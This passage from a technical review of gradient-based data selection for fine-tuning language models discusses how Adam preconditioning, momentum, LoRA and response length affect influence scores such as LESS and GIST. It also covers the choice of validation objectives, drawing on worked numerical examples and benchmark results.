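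The increase can change the ranking because it depends on the candidate and is not equal for every parameter. At the first checkpoint, again ignoring momentum, a gradient entry three times the typical size leads to an update only about 1.3 times the typical size. The score therefore compresses large entries, which a real step would not do, because in a real batch the candidate supplies 1/128 of the gradient and barely affects the denominator. The mismatch would be smaller for parameters where most examples have similar gradients.

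The same dependence makes Adam's update nonlinear, so scores for single examples no longer add up to the predicted effect of a batch. On the first step of a run, Adam would turn B's gradient alone into (−1, 1) and C's alone into (1, 0), before multiplying by the negative learning rate. The average of these two vectors is (0, 0.5), which has an inner product of 0.5 with the validation gradient. A batch containing both examples has the average gradient (0.15, 0.5), which Adam turns into (1, 1), with an inner product of 3. Under SGD the two calculations would agree exactly. *Filter-then-Weight* (Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2026) cites this lack of additivity as one reason to evaluate examples jointly.

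Because of momentum, nine-tenths of Adam's new first moment comes from earlier batches, and this part is the same for every candidate. If the denominator is fixed, the shared part adds the same amount to every inner product and can't affect the ranking. In the full formula, each candidate changes the denominator a little, so the shared part doesn't quite cancel and can affect the ranking.

Momentum doesn't cancel under cosine similarity. Suppose the stored first moment in the example is (1, −0.05). If we rescale and drop the factor of 0.1 that all candidates share, momentum adds (9, −4.5) to both A and B.

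- The inner products rise from 7 and 8 to 20.5 and 21.5. B stays ahead by 1.
- The cosines change from 0.61 and 0.36 to 0.92 and 0.99. A was ahead without momentum, and B is ahead with it.

How often this happens depends on the size of the momentum term. If examples vary as assumed above, the inserted gradient is about five times as long as the momentum term, because averaging over batches has cancelled most of the noise in the momentum. A persistent gradient direction shared by many examples would survive the averaging and make momentum more important. A cosine score would then partly measure whether the warm-up run was already moving in a useful direction.

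Finally, only a tenth of a gradient enters the first moment at the step where it is computed, and Adam applies the rest over later steps. If the validation gradient and the denominators stayed constant, every candidate's total effect would be ten times its immediate effect, so the ranking would be the same. Both change during training, which is covered in the section on later steps.

### Freezing the second moment

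A simpler version of the score avoids some of these problems. Instead of inserting the candidate into the second moment, one can keep the stored value and treat Adam's preconditioner as a fixed list of numbers, as the two-parameter example did. *Filter-then-Weight*, a method that picks and weights examples from each incoming batch during training, uses

$$\Gamma(z,\theta_t) \approx D\odot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t), \qquad D = \frac{1-\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1^{\,t})\,(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)}$$

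where $\hat v$ is the corrected second moment from the previous step and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The momentum term drops out as well. Wang and colleagues justify the approximation by noting that past gradients dominate the second moment, so it changes slowly between neighbouring steps.

This describes real training reasonably well, where each new gradient is a batch average. According to the calculation above, it poorly describes inserting a single candidate's gradient after 106 steps. Freezing is therefore a cruder approximation of the LESS formula, but it probably captures the candidate's role in a batch better. It also makes the score linear again, so the scores of a batch's members add up to the first-order prediction for the whole batch, apart from the momentum they share.

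Linearity has a practical benefit. Multiplying the candidate's gradient by $D$ before taking the inner product gives the same result as multiplying the validation gradient by $D$:

$$\nabla L\cdot(D\odot\nabla\ell) = (D\odot\nabla L)\cdot\nabla\ell$$

In the example, dividing (2, 1) by the roots (1, 0.1) gives (2, 10). The inner products of this rescaled vector with the raw gradients of A and B are 7 and 8, as before. For a pool of 270,679 candidates, one can rescale a single validation gradient at each checkpoint and leave every candidate's gradient unchanged. This only rearranges the calculation, so the score still has one factor of $D$. The rearrangement doesn't work for the LESS formula, because its denominator is different for each candidate.

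The rearrangement is exact only for inner products. A cosine also divides by the length of the candidate's vector, which rescaling changes. B's cosine with the validation gradient is 0.36 if one rescales B's gradient and 0.55 if one rescales the validation gradient instead, although the inner product is 8 in both cases. Developers who normalize their scores therefore have to decide whether to use the length of the candidate's gradient before or after rescaling.

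Adam's stored second moments can't be applied to randomly projected gradients, because Adam rescales individual parameters and each entry of a projected gradient mixes many of them. Wang and colleagues instead keep a separate second-moment average of the projected gradients. This adds negligible computation, but it rescales mixtures of parameters, so the preconditioner differs from the one Adam applies in training. LESS avoids this problem by computing the Adam update before projecting.

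### How much the Adam correction helps

Xia and colleagues tested whether accounting for Adam leads to better training data. They selected 5% of the pool with each of three scores: the Adam score, the SGD score with raw gradients, and a sign score, which replaces each entry of the candidate's gradient with +1 or −1. The sign score imitates Adam's first step. They cite earlier theoretical work suggesting that Adam stays close to this behavior during fine-tuning. If so, the stored optimizer state would be unnecessary. For this comparison, they used a warm-up run on the full pool instead of the usual 5%.

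| Selection method | MMLU | TyDiQA | BIG-Bench Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| SGD score | 50.9 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Sign score | 49.7 | 54.8 | 39.0 | 47.8 |
| Adam score | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 | 50.5 |

Raw gradients provide most of the improvement over random selection. The SGD score adds 3.7 points on average, and the Adam correction adds another 0.8. SGD is slightly ahead on TyDiQA. Adam's lead comes mainly from BIG-Bench Hard, where it is 1.9 points, or about 17 of the 920 test questions.

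That lead could easily be noise. Xia and colleagues give no standard deviations for the comparison, but in their main Llama-2-7B results, LESS varied by 0.5 to 0.7 points between random seeds on each benchmark. If the scores in the table come from single runs with similar variation, the seeds alone would give the difference between two averages a standard deviation of about 0.5 points.

The long warm-up run also favours the Adam score. It takes about 8,460 steps, so even the first checkpoint has a second moment built from more than 2,000 batches, and the insertion error estimated above would be about 7% instead of 50%. This test does not show whether Adam scores beat SGD scores after the default warm-up. With the default 5% warm-up, the Adam score averaged 49.3, less than the SGD score with the long warm-up.

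In another experiment, Xia and colleagues scored candidates with the original Llama-2-7B, without any warm-up, and selection averaged 46.2, about the same as random. They had to use SGD scores because no Adam state was available for the pre-trained model. Since SGD scores did well after a warm-up, the lack of Adam state probably explains little of the failure. The model itself seems to need some training on the pool before its gradients become useful for selection.

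The sign score did no better than random selection on BIG-Bench Hard, which is more informative than the small gap between SGD and Adam. Taking signs gives equal weight to all 135 million LoRA parameters, including those where the candidate's gradient is close to zero and its sign may be mostly noise. The Adam score lies between the SGD and sign scores because it preserves differences in size within a candidate's gradient, except where large entries increase their own denominators. If shrinking those entries is harmful, a frozen preconditioner might do better than the original LESS formula, but Xia and colleagues didn't include one.

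### LoRA and interactions between parameters

Adam's preconditioner is diagonal, meaning it multiplies each parameter's gradient by a separate number and ignores interactions between parameters. Min and colleagues argue that this is poorly suited to LoRA. The matrices that LoRA trains, $B$ and $A$, affect the model only through their product $BA$, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. For example, if $B$ and $A$ are single numbers, both equal to 1, raising either one by 0.1 raises the product by 0.1, but raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 only changes the product to 0.99.

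Their proof assumes that the loss is locally quadratic in the original weights. It shows that the Hessian of the loss with respect to the LoRA parameters has a nonzero entry for any two parameters in the same row of $A$ whenever the loss couples the corresponding directions in the original weights. A diagonal matrix has zeros for all these off-diagonal entries, so its error is at least as large as the terms it omits, whatever its diagonal entries are.

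*LoRA Done RITE* (Yen, Si and colleagues, 2024) independently supports the concern about LoRA and Adam. Multiplying one LoRA matrix by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the model unchanged, but Adam then makes a different update. For example, if each matrix is a single number, the pair 1 and 1 has the same product as the pair 10 and 0.1. If Adam raises each number by 0.01, the product rises by 0.02 for the first pair and by 0.10 for the second. Yen, Si and colleagues prove that no diagonal preconditioner can avoid such differences in general. Their optimizer, which uses small matrices in place of separate numbers, raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on the GSM8K maths problems from 48.4% with Adam to 55.5%.

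However, both papers show mainly that Adam is an imperfect optimizer for LoRA, not that the Adam score mispredicts an Adam step. If developers train with Adam, its diagonal preconditioner determines how the parameters move, however much they interact. The first-order estimate needs only that move and the slope of the validation loss. The interactions matter for the second-order term and the effects on later steps. Min and colleagues start from a different ideal, a Newton step, which multiplies the candidate's gradient by the inverse Hessian of the validation loss. A score based on that step measures how useful the example would be to an optimizer that developers won't use in the final run. Such a score could still select better data, but experiments would have to show this.

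The Hessian is too large to compute, so their method, GIST, looks for the main directions in the validation gradients. It works as follows:

1. After one epoch of warm-up training, compute a separate gradient for each validation example and stack them as the rows of a matrix.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation among the rows. Keep the top 150 for MMLU, 50 for BIG-Bench Hard and 9 for TyDiQA.
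3. Project every candidate's gradient onto these directions, discarding the rest.
4. Take the cosine between each projected candidate and each projected validation gradient, and use the candidate's highest cosine as its score.

Min and colleagues used the same pool, budget and training settings as Xia and colleagues, with three seeds. The table gives the average improvement over the base model on the three benchmarks, in percentage points.

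| Model | Random 5% | LESS 5% | GIST 5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +2.6 | +5.9 | +6.2 | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.9 | +3.3 | +4.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.2 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +0.9 |

For each model, GIST has the highest average score of the selection methods, although LESS beats it on one of the three benchmarks. According to the abstract of *GIST*, the method needs 25% of the computing time and 0.29% of the storage that LESS does. Warm-up and gradient computation took 13.5 hours on a single A100 for GIST and 54 hours for LESS.

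These gains probably do not come from handling interactions between parameters, because GIST differs from LESS in other ways too, including the number of checkpoints. On Llama-3.2-3B, GIST with one checkpoint had an average score of 57.8, against 56.6 for LESS, which uses four. When Min and colleagues ran GIST with four checkpoints, its average fell to 56.8, removing most of the advantage. Using one checkpoint also explains why GIST is faster, since computing the gradients takes up most of the time and is four times quicker with one checkpoint than with four.

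The TyDiQA results raise a further doubt. With nine validation examples and nine directions, the projection keeps everything in the validation gradients, so it doesn't change a candidate's inner product with any of them. The only change is that GIST divides by the length of the candidate's projected gradient instead of the length of its full gradient. GIST's largest gain over LESS, from 67.1 to 69.2 on Llama-3.2-3B, occurred in this setting. This is a good result for a score with no Adam correction, but it depends on raw inner products and a new normalization.

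GIST stores at most 150 numbers per candidate for each task, while LESS stores 8,192 per candidate for each checkpoint. Min and colleagues measured 217 MB for GIST and 75 GB for LESS, although Xia and colleagues reported only 17.7 GB for a gradient store of the same dimensions. GIST's projection depends on the validation set, so each new target task requires another pass over the gradients of the whole pool, whereas the LESS store can be reused for any number of tasks.

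### Scoring with one optimizer and training with another

The derivation implies that the score should match the optimizer used for training. In *OptiSelect*, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) tested this directly, but in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. They trained models with 124 million and 720 million parameters from scratch. At each step they drew twice as many documents as the batch needed, scored them all against a fixed set of benchmark questions, and trained on the half chosen by score. They computed the scores with frozen optimizer states and penalized documents that resembled others already in the batch.

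Their five optimizers transform gradients very differently. AdamW is Adam with a separate rule that shrinks the weights, and AdEMAMix adds a second, slower momentum average. Sophia divides by an estimate of curvature, and Lion keeps only the sign of each entry in the update. Muon, which they ran in a variant called D-Muon, makes each weight matrix's update close to orthogonal, so that no direction within it dominates. Selecting examples with each optimizer's own score lowered the loss on the benchmark questions by 0.10 to 0.14 for AdamW and AdEMAMix, and by less than 0.03 for Sophia. With Lion, the loss fell by 0.018 in the small model and rose slightly in the larger one. With Muon, it rose by 0.015 in the small model and fell by 0.049 in the larger one.

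Fan and colleagues then tested the scores of all five optimizers with both AdamW and Muon training. The AdamW score worked best in both cases. With Muon training, its lead was clear, and even plain SGD scores worked better than Muon scores. With AdamW training, scores based on Lion or Sophia were hardly better than no selection.

Their explanation is that selection can help only if the scores differ enough between candidates. In their model, where scores are normally distributed and training uses the higher-scoring half of the candidates, the extra fall in loss per step is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the scores. Lion takes the sign of a mixture that is mostly momentum, so changing the candidate rarely changes the sign, and all candidates get nearly the same score. This is the shared momentum problem again, but here it affects inner products. The theory is less convincing as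 a reason to prefer AdamW over SGD, because multiplying all scores by ten would widen their spread without changing which documents rank highest.

The Muon result is also weaker evidence against matching than it appears. Computing an exact Muon score takes a lot of computation, so Fan and colleagues used a simpler substitute that behaves differently, and the substitute may have caused the poor result. They ran each configuration with only one random seed. Selection also required gradients for twice as many documents as the model trained on, and ordinary training on that many documents beat selection for all five optimizers.

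In fine-tuning experiments on OLMo-2 models with 7 billion parameters, Jung and colleagues compared SGD and Adam preconditioners within SAFE-DRIFT, which limits unwanted changes to a model's other behaviour. The better choice varied by task. They still recommend matching the preconditioner to the optimizer used for training, which is what the derivation supports, but neither their results nor those of Xia and colleagues give much reason to expect a large gain from it.

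## Correcting for response length

The LESS score replaces the inner product in the first-order estimate with a cosine. Xia and colleagues made this change because short responses tend to have gradients with larger norms than long ones, so ranking by inner product fills the training set with very short answers.

### Why long responses have small gradients

The loss of an example is an average over its response tokens, so its gradient is also an average. For a response of $T$ tokens with token gradients $g_1,\dots,g_T$,

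$$\nabla\ell(z;\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

An example's gradient is the average of its token gradients, which point in different directions and partly cancel. Xia and colleagues found that the norms of both the gradient and the Adam update fall as responses get longer. Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 instruction examples and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps. They found that gradient norm and response length were negatively correlated throughout training on all four datasets they checked.

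Xia and colleagues sketch a simple model of the effect. Suppose each token gradient is the sum of a direction $s$ that the whole response shares, perhaps because of its topic, and random noise that is independent from token to token. If the noise has a typical norm of $\sigma$, the expected squared norm of the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\ell\|^2 = \|s\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

Averaging the gradient over more tokens shrinks the noise but leaves the shared part unchanged. If each token's gradient has a shared part of norm 1 and noise of norm 3, the averaged gradient has a typical norm of 3.2 for one token, 1.4 for 10 tokens and 1.04 for 100.

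Xia and colleagues doubt that the noise is independent, because the tokens of a response are related in meaning. If one token's gradient deviates from the shared direction, its neighbours' gradients probably deviate similarly, and such deviations don't cancel. With a correlation of 0.2 between the noise of any two tokens, the typical norm would be 1.9 for 10 tokens and 1.7 for 100, so it would shrink less and level off at a higher value than with independent noise.

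Long responses may also contain a larger share of tokens that teach the model little. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) offers this explanation after finding that the gradient norm falls roughly as 1/log T, which would halve it between 10 and 100 tokens. *T-SHIRT* (2025) supports the premise by showing that seeing the instruction only slightly changes the log-probability of a large fraction of response tokens in instruction datasets. If these tokens also have small gradients, averaging over them shrinks the useful part of the gradient along with the noise.

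### How short responses reach the top of the ranking

Take the validation gradient (2, 1) from the earlier examples, and a four-token response with these token gradients:

| Token | Gradient | Inner product with (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.8, 1.4) | 5 |
| 2 | (−0.2, −0.6) | −1 |
| 3 | (1.8, −0.6) | 3 |
| 4 | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 |
| Average | (0.8, 0.4) | 2 |

The average points in the same direction as the validation gradient, so its cosine is 1. A response with a single token whose gradient is (1.8, −0.6), the same as token 3, has a cosine of only 0.71. But its inner product is 3, so it outscores the long response by that measure.

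Short responses would be overrepresented at the top of the ranking even if they were no more useful on average, because their scores vary more. Suppose the per-token inner products vary independently around a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 5. A response's score then has a mean of 1 at any length, but its standard deviation is 1.6 for 10 tokens and 0.5 for 100. If the scores are normally distributed, about 10% of the 10-token responses score above 3, compared with 3 in 100,000 of the 100-token responses. Short responses would also be overrepresented at the bottom, but only the top-ranked examples are selected.

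The first-order estimate is still correct, because with a small enough SGD step, training on the one-token response does lower the validation loss more than training on the four-token response. Xia and colleagues make the same point, and trace the problem to choosing whole responses when only some of their tokens help. They also suggest that a model trained only on short responses can't learn to write the long answers that many tasks require, a limitation that the next-step effect doesn't capture.

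The ranking also depends on how the training program averages the loss. The calculation above gives each example in a batch equal weight, regardless of its length. If the program instead averages over all the tokens in the batch, each example contributes the sum of its token gradients divided by the number of tokens in the batch. The four-token response then contributes 8/5 and the one-token response 3/5, so the longer response ranks higher without any correction.

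### What cosine similarity discards

The cosine puts the four-token response ahead, 1 to 0.71, because it divides the inner product by the norms of both vectors.

Dividing by the gradient norms removes the size of the candidate's SGD step from the score. Multiplying a candidate's gradient by ten would make its step ten times as large but leave its cosine unchanged. The score is therefore proportional to the change in loss that would follow if training rescaled every candidate's update to the same norm. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do this, so the score no longer predicts the actual change in loss.

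Cosine similarity ignores gradient magnitude, which matters most for examples the model has already learned. If every token in a response has a probability near 1, the gradient is close to zero and training on the response changes almost nothing. Cosine similarity can still rank that example first if its gradient is closely aligned with the target gradient. Normalization also limits the influence of outliers with very large gradients, such as the misclassified articles that Garima and colleagues had to filter out. An improvement from normalization could therefore come partly from handling outliers better rather than from correcting for length.

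The cosine may even overcorrect. In the earlier model with a shared part of norm 1 and noise of norm 3, if the noise is at right angles to the validation gradient, the inner product is the same at every length, so there is no bias to remove. But the noise lowers the cosine more for short responses. If the shared direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the validation gradient, a 10-token response scores about 0.36 and a 100-token response about 0.48. The right amount of correction depends on how the noise is distributed, which the cosine doesn't take into account.

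### The ablation in LESS

Xia and colleagues tested normalization by selecting 5% of the pool for Llama-2-7B with and without it. The table shows the benchmark score after training and, in brackets, the average length of the selected responses in tokens.

| Selection | MMLU | TyDiQA | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 (105) | 52.7 (105) | 38.9 (105) |
| Inner product | 47.3 (11) | 52.3 (20) | 37.4 (19) |
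| Cosine | 50.2 (15) | 56.2 (44) | 41.5 (101) |

Without normalization, selection did worse than random on two of the three benchmarks. Normalization added 2.9 to 4.1 points, several times the variation between random seeds. The average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the Adam correction in the separate test described earlier, so normalization appears to matter more.

Length probably explains much of the gain on BIG-Bench Hard, where the model has to write out its reasoning before answering. The average length of the selected responses grew from 19 tokens to 101, about the same as in a random sample.

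With normalization, the responses selected for MMLU grew by only four tokens on average, to about a seventh of the average for the random selection, yet the score rose by 2.9 points. Most of that gain must come from choosing different short responses rather than longer ones. It can't come from more training text either, because the normalized selection contains about 200,000 response tokens and the random one about 1.4 million.

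Short responses may suit MMLU, whose answers are single letters. Xia and colleagues report that LESS mostly chose FLAN V2 examples for this benchmark, and responses in FLAN V2 average 31 tokens. But the selected responses are half that long, so some length bias may remain. The ablation can't separate the two explanations, because it doesn't compare short and long responses that are equally relevant to the task.

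Other researchers have mostly kept the normalization. Nikdan and colleagues use it, and so does *ClusterUCB* (2025), which reduces the computation needed for selection. Schmidt and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Wang, Zhu and colleagues that normalizes both vectors and recomputes the scores during training. The method outperformed LESS on general benchmarks, but LESS also normalizes, so the advantage more likely comes from recomputing the scores.

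*CompassPlay* (2026) compared the cosine and the inner product directly, but in reinforcement learning. Its method rewards a proposer for writing problems whose gradients align with a reference gradient. On the kinds of problem used in training, accuracy over the last 50 training steps averaged 58.3% with the cosine and 56.0% with the inner product. On other kinds, the averages were 48.1% and 45.2%, although the inner product was ahead until about step 160. This would make sense if large gradients speed up progress at first and cause problems later, but each score was tested in only one run.

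### Length effects that normalization leaves behind

The cosine removes the effect of an averaged gradient's norm but not any bias in its direction. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, suspect that averaging also biases the direction. They computed cosine scores between a large set of reasoning examples and validation examples from seven benchmarks. MMLU had the shortest validation responses and the highest average scores. Across six of the benchmarks, the correlation between average score and average response length was −0.77.

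This is weak evidence of a length effect. A correlation that strong among six points would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and that figure doesn't account for leaving out the seventh benchmark, IFEval, which did not fit the pattern. Across individual validation examples the correlation was only −0.08, and Dai and colleagues found no clear negative trend within any benchmark. They conclude that length is only part of the explanation, and that other differences between tasks, such as style or complexity, may also matter. Their remedy, which doesn't use length, is to subtract the mean score over all candidates for each validation example and divide by the standard deviation, so that no validation example dominates just because its scores are high. With Llama-3-8B, this raised the average over the seven benchmarks by 0.1 to 0.7 points, depending on the budget.

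Developers can also control length directly when they choose the training set. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tried this in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, using a pool of 5,000 GSM8K school maths problems and 5,000 Dolly examples, with GSM8K as the target. They define the score as an inner product. The 1,000 highest-scoring examples were all maths problems of similar length, and training Qwen3-4B on them gave 26.3% accuracy, compared with 38.9% for random selection.

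Random examples with the same length profile as the high-scoring ones gave 32.3%, which Su and colleagues take as a sign that narrow length coverage causes part of the loss. But this control also contained more maths problems than plain random selection, and outperformed it in one of three trials. When the selection had to include an equal number of examples from each of four length groups, it still consisted entirely of maths problems, and accuracy on a 200-question test was 10.0%. Accuracy reached 65.5% only when half the examples also had to come from Dolly.

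### Alternatives to the cosine

*In Good GRACEs* multiplies the gradient by log T, where T is the number of tokens in the response, instead of dividing it by its norm. This preserves the relative gradient norms of responses of the same length, so an example the model has already learned still gets a low score. The rule fails for one-token responses because log 1 is zero. It was developed for choosing which larger model should generate training data for a smaller one, not for selecting individual examples.

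Xia and colleagues consider scoring each token separately the more fundamental solution. In the four-token response above, training on every token except the second would raise the inner product from 2 to 3. In 2024, they judged that scoring tokens separately took too much computation for language models. Responses in their pool average 105 tokens, so they would need about 28.5 million token gradients per checkpoint instead of 270,679 example gradients.

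The inner products are symmetric, so they can be estimated with less computation. If a small step on a token lowers the validation loss by some amount, an equally large SGD step on the validation set lowers that token's loss by the same amount, to first order. One can therefore update the model on the validation set and measure how each candidate token's loss changes, without computing any candidate gradients. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) uses per-token loss differences between two models in this way and combines them into one score per example. To counter length bias, it divides the candidates into 10 groups by length and selects within each group. If the number selected from each group is proportional to the group's size, the training set will have roughly the same mix of lengths as the pool, which may not suit a target like MMLU.

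Other token-level methods don't measure the effect on a validation set. *Token Cleaning* (2025) compares each token's loss before and after fine-tuning, and assumes that tokens whose loss falls are good training data. *T-SHIRT* scores an example using only the response tokens that depend most on the instruction. *TRIM* (2025) computes token scores from the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others.

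*Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) computes the inner product between each response token's gradient and a validation direction. It uses 200 maths examples for its exact reference scores. The method shortens prompts and chooses response tokens, and the two choices affect each other. A response token's gradient depends on the prompt before it, so removing part of the prompt can change which response tokens are worth training on.

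## Choosing the validation examples and the objective

The corrections described so far change the candidate's side of the score. The other side is the validation gradient, which depends on the validation examples and the objective that developers choose. If either represents the task poorly, even an accurate score will select the wrong data.

### How a few examples become a gradient

For each checkpoint, Xia and colleagues average the validation gradients within each subtask. These averages cover only five examples for each MMLU subject, three for each of BIG-Bench Hard's 23 tasks, and one for each TyDiQA language. LESS compares a candidate with each average and keeps the highest score.

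The average gradient of a small validation set can easily point in the wrong direction. Suppose the validation gradient (2, 1) from the two-parameter model is the average of two examples with gradients (4, −1) and (0, 3). Against the average, candidate A scores 2.5 and candidate B scores −1. Against the second example alone, A scores 1.5 and B scores 3, so a developer who had collected only that example would choose B.

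The signal-and-noise model used for response length gives a rough estimate of how much averaging validation gradients helps. If each gradient is a shared task direction of norm 1 plus independent noise of norm 3, the average of $n$ gradients has a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+9/n}$ with the task direction. That is 0.32 for one example, 0.50 for three, 0.60 for five and 0.98 for 285. Averaging all 285 MMLU examples would remove most of the noise, but it would also combine 57 subjects into a single direction that might not suit any of them.

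Even so, a few validation examples can be enough to improve on random selection. With ten per task, LESS scored 21.0 on the GSM8K maths problems, compared with 17.0 for random selection. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, LESS scored 48.0 and random selection 41.0.

The scores also depend on the reference responses in the validation examples. One multiple-choice example has the response "The answer is: A". The loss averages over all of its tokens, although only the letter depends on the question. A BIG-Bench Hard example includes reasoning that says basketball's Western Conference Finals are part of the NBA Finals, when they are the round before. A candidate training example that makes the model more likely to write this mistake gets a higher score for it.

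### Why a lower loss need not mean better answers

*LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that high-scoring candidates tend to lower the validation loss, both for LESS and for a variant that needs fewer computing resources. But developers usually care about correct answers, and validation loss can diverge from accuracy in several ways.

In a long response, the tokens that decide whether the answer is correct make up a small part of the loss. For example, a reference response might have 99 tokens of reasoning and one token for the final answer. If training raises the probability of each reasoning token from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers that of the answer from 0.6 to 0.4, the average loss per token falls by a quarter, from 0.69 to 0.51, even though the model may now prefer a wrong answer.

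The loss can also rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on three questions and 0.4 on a fourth, which it gets wrong. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training makes the model more confident and these probabilities become 0.99 and 0.01, it still gets three out of four right, but its average loss nearly doubles to 1.16.

The loss also measures each token's probability given the preceding tokens of the reference response. At test time the model continues from its own text, including any mistakes, and it may reach the right answer in different words from the reference.

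Xia and colleagues plotted validation loss and accuracy across fine-tuning checkpoints for their three models. Lower loss did not always come with higher accuracy. LESS still improved accuracy over the baselines, but Xia and colleagues suggest that objectives other than validation loss might work better.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the use of loss for a related decision, choosing which checkpoint of a finished run to keep. In 60 runs on maths data, the checkpoint with the lowest loss on about 300 validation examples was 0.70 points less accurate on test questions than the final checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint by the accuracy of its generated answers did about as well as keeping the final one.

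They also varied the size of the validation set. Going from 32 examples to about 300 improved selection by generated accuracy by 0.32 points, but improved selection by loss by only 0.05, with a confidence interval that included zero. If noise were the main problem with the loss, ten times as many examples should have helped more. The result is less clear on commonsense questions, where going from 32 to 1,024 examples changed selection by loss by somewhere between −0.22 and +1.13 points. Choosing a checkpoint is also a different problem from choosing data, though both depend on validation loss predicting accuracy.

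### Replacing the loss with a task metric

The first-order derivation works for any differentiable validation loss $L$, not only cross-entropy. To increase another differentiable quantity $J$, developers can set $L = -J$. The candidate's loss $\ell$ remains cross-entropy because the final run still minimizes that loss. Only the validation gradient changes, so developers can reuse stored candidate gradients with a new objective. Xia and colleagues suggest a differentiable measure of toxicity as one possible objective.

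Accuracy itself doesn't work as $J$. A tiny change to the parameters usually leaves the generated answer unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric*, get around this with the policy gradient, a standard tool from reinforcement learning. It replaces the grade of one answer with the expected grade $R$ over all the answers $y$ that the model might give to question $x$:

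$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[R(y)], \qquad \nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The expected grade changes smoothly with the parameters even if each response is graded only as right or wrong. The basic method is to sample several responses to each validation question, grade them, and average the gradients of their log-probabilities, each multiplied by the response's grade. The grader can be a test that runs generated code, or a reward model, a model trained to rate responses. With a reward model, the validation questions don't need reference answers.

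When only one response is correct, this gradient is the cross-entropy gradient with its sign reversed, multiplied by the probability of that response. The new objective therefore gives more weight to questions that the model already has some chance of answering correctly. When several wordings are correct, the objective counts all of them, which cross-entropy on a single reference response cannot do.

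Wang and colleagues report that NICE outperformed selection methods based on loss, and that training on the examples it selected often beat training on the full dataset. NICE is probably noisy on hard questions. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, 20 samples will contain no correct answer in about 82% of cases. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, the question then contributes nothing to the gradient.

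### Learning from pairs of responses

Some objectives compare a better response with a worse one. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProDS*, use the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Two models answer each validation instruction, and GPT-4 judges the answers. Guo and colleagues always label the second model's answer as preferred. Pairs in which it really was better give a direction to move towards, and the other pairs give a direction to avoid. A candidate's score combines its similarity to the first direction, $\Gamma^+$, with its similarity to the second, $\Gamma^-$:

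$$\text{score} = \lambda\,\Gamma^+ - (1-\lambda)\,\Gamma^-$$

A random search chooses a separate $\lambda$ for each candidate to maximize the sum of all scores, which undermines the penalty. If $\lambda$ must lie between 0 and 1, the best value is always 0 or 1, so the score becomes the larger of $\Gamma^+$ and $-\Gamma^-$. A candidate with $\Gamma^+ = 0.5$ and $\Gamma^- = 0.4$ would score 0.5, the same as one with $\Gamma^+ = 0.5$ and $\Gamma^- = -0.4$.

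With Llama-2-7B and the same pool and budget as LESS, ProDS scored 50.8 on MMLU and 56.6 on TyDiQA, compared with 50.2 and 56.2 for LESS. These gains are about as large as the variation between random seeds in the original LESS results.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, also use pairs, but change how much each one counts. For each target question $q$, they take the model's probability of the good response and of the bad response, each adjusted for length. The model's preference $\pi_q$ is the good response's share of the total. The objective is the average over questions of $-\log(1-\pi_q)$, and its gradient is

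$$\nabla J = -\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\pi_q\,(g_q^+ - g_q^-)$$

where $Q$ is the set of target questions and $g_q^+$ and $g_q^-$ are the loss gradients of the good and bad responses. A pair therefore counts more if the model already prefers the good response. Lin and colleagues argue that training can strengthen such behaviour more easily.

The objective determines how much weight each pair gets. Maximizing $\log\pi_q$ would weight each pair by $1-\pi_q$, giving the most weight to pairs that the model gets wrong. Under the PRISM objective, raising $\pi_q$ from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.3 to a question's reward, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.6, which reverses the model's preference, adds only 0.8. Lin and colleagues prove that, to first order, their weighting increases this reward at least as much as equal weighting does. This result follows from how they define the reward and doesn't show that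 a higher reward means more correct answers.

The table shows PRISM's lead over LESS in points, averaged over three runs. The tests used a pool like that of LESS and a 5% budget. TyDiQA's F1 score measures word overlap with the correct answer, and MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems.

| Model | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDiQA (F1) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −1.6 | −3.6 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
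| Llama-2-13B | +0.1 | −0.3 | +4.5 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.6 | +1.5 | +4.0 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.2 | +1.9 | +2.6 | +0.1 |

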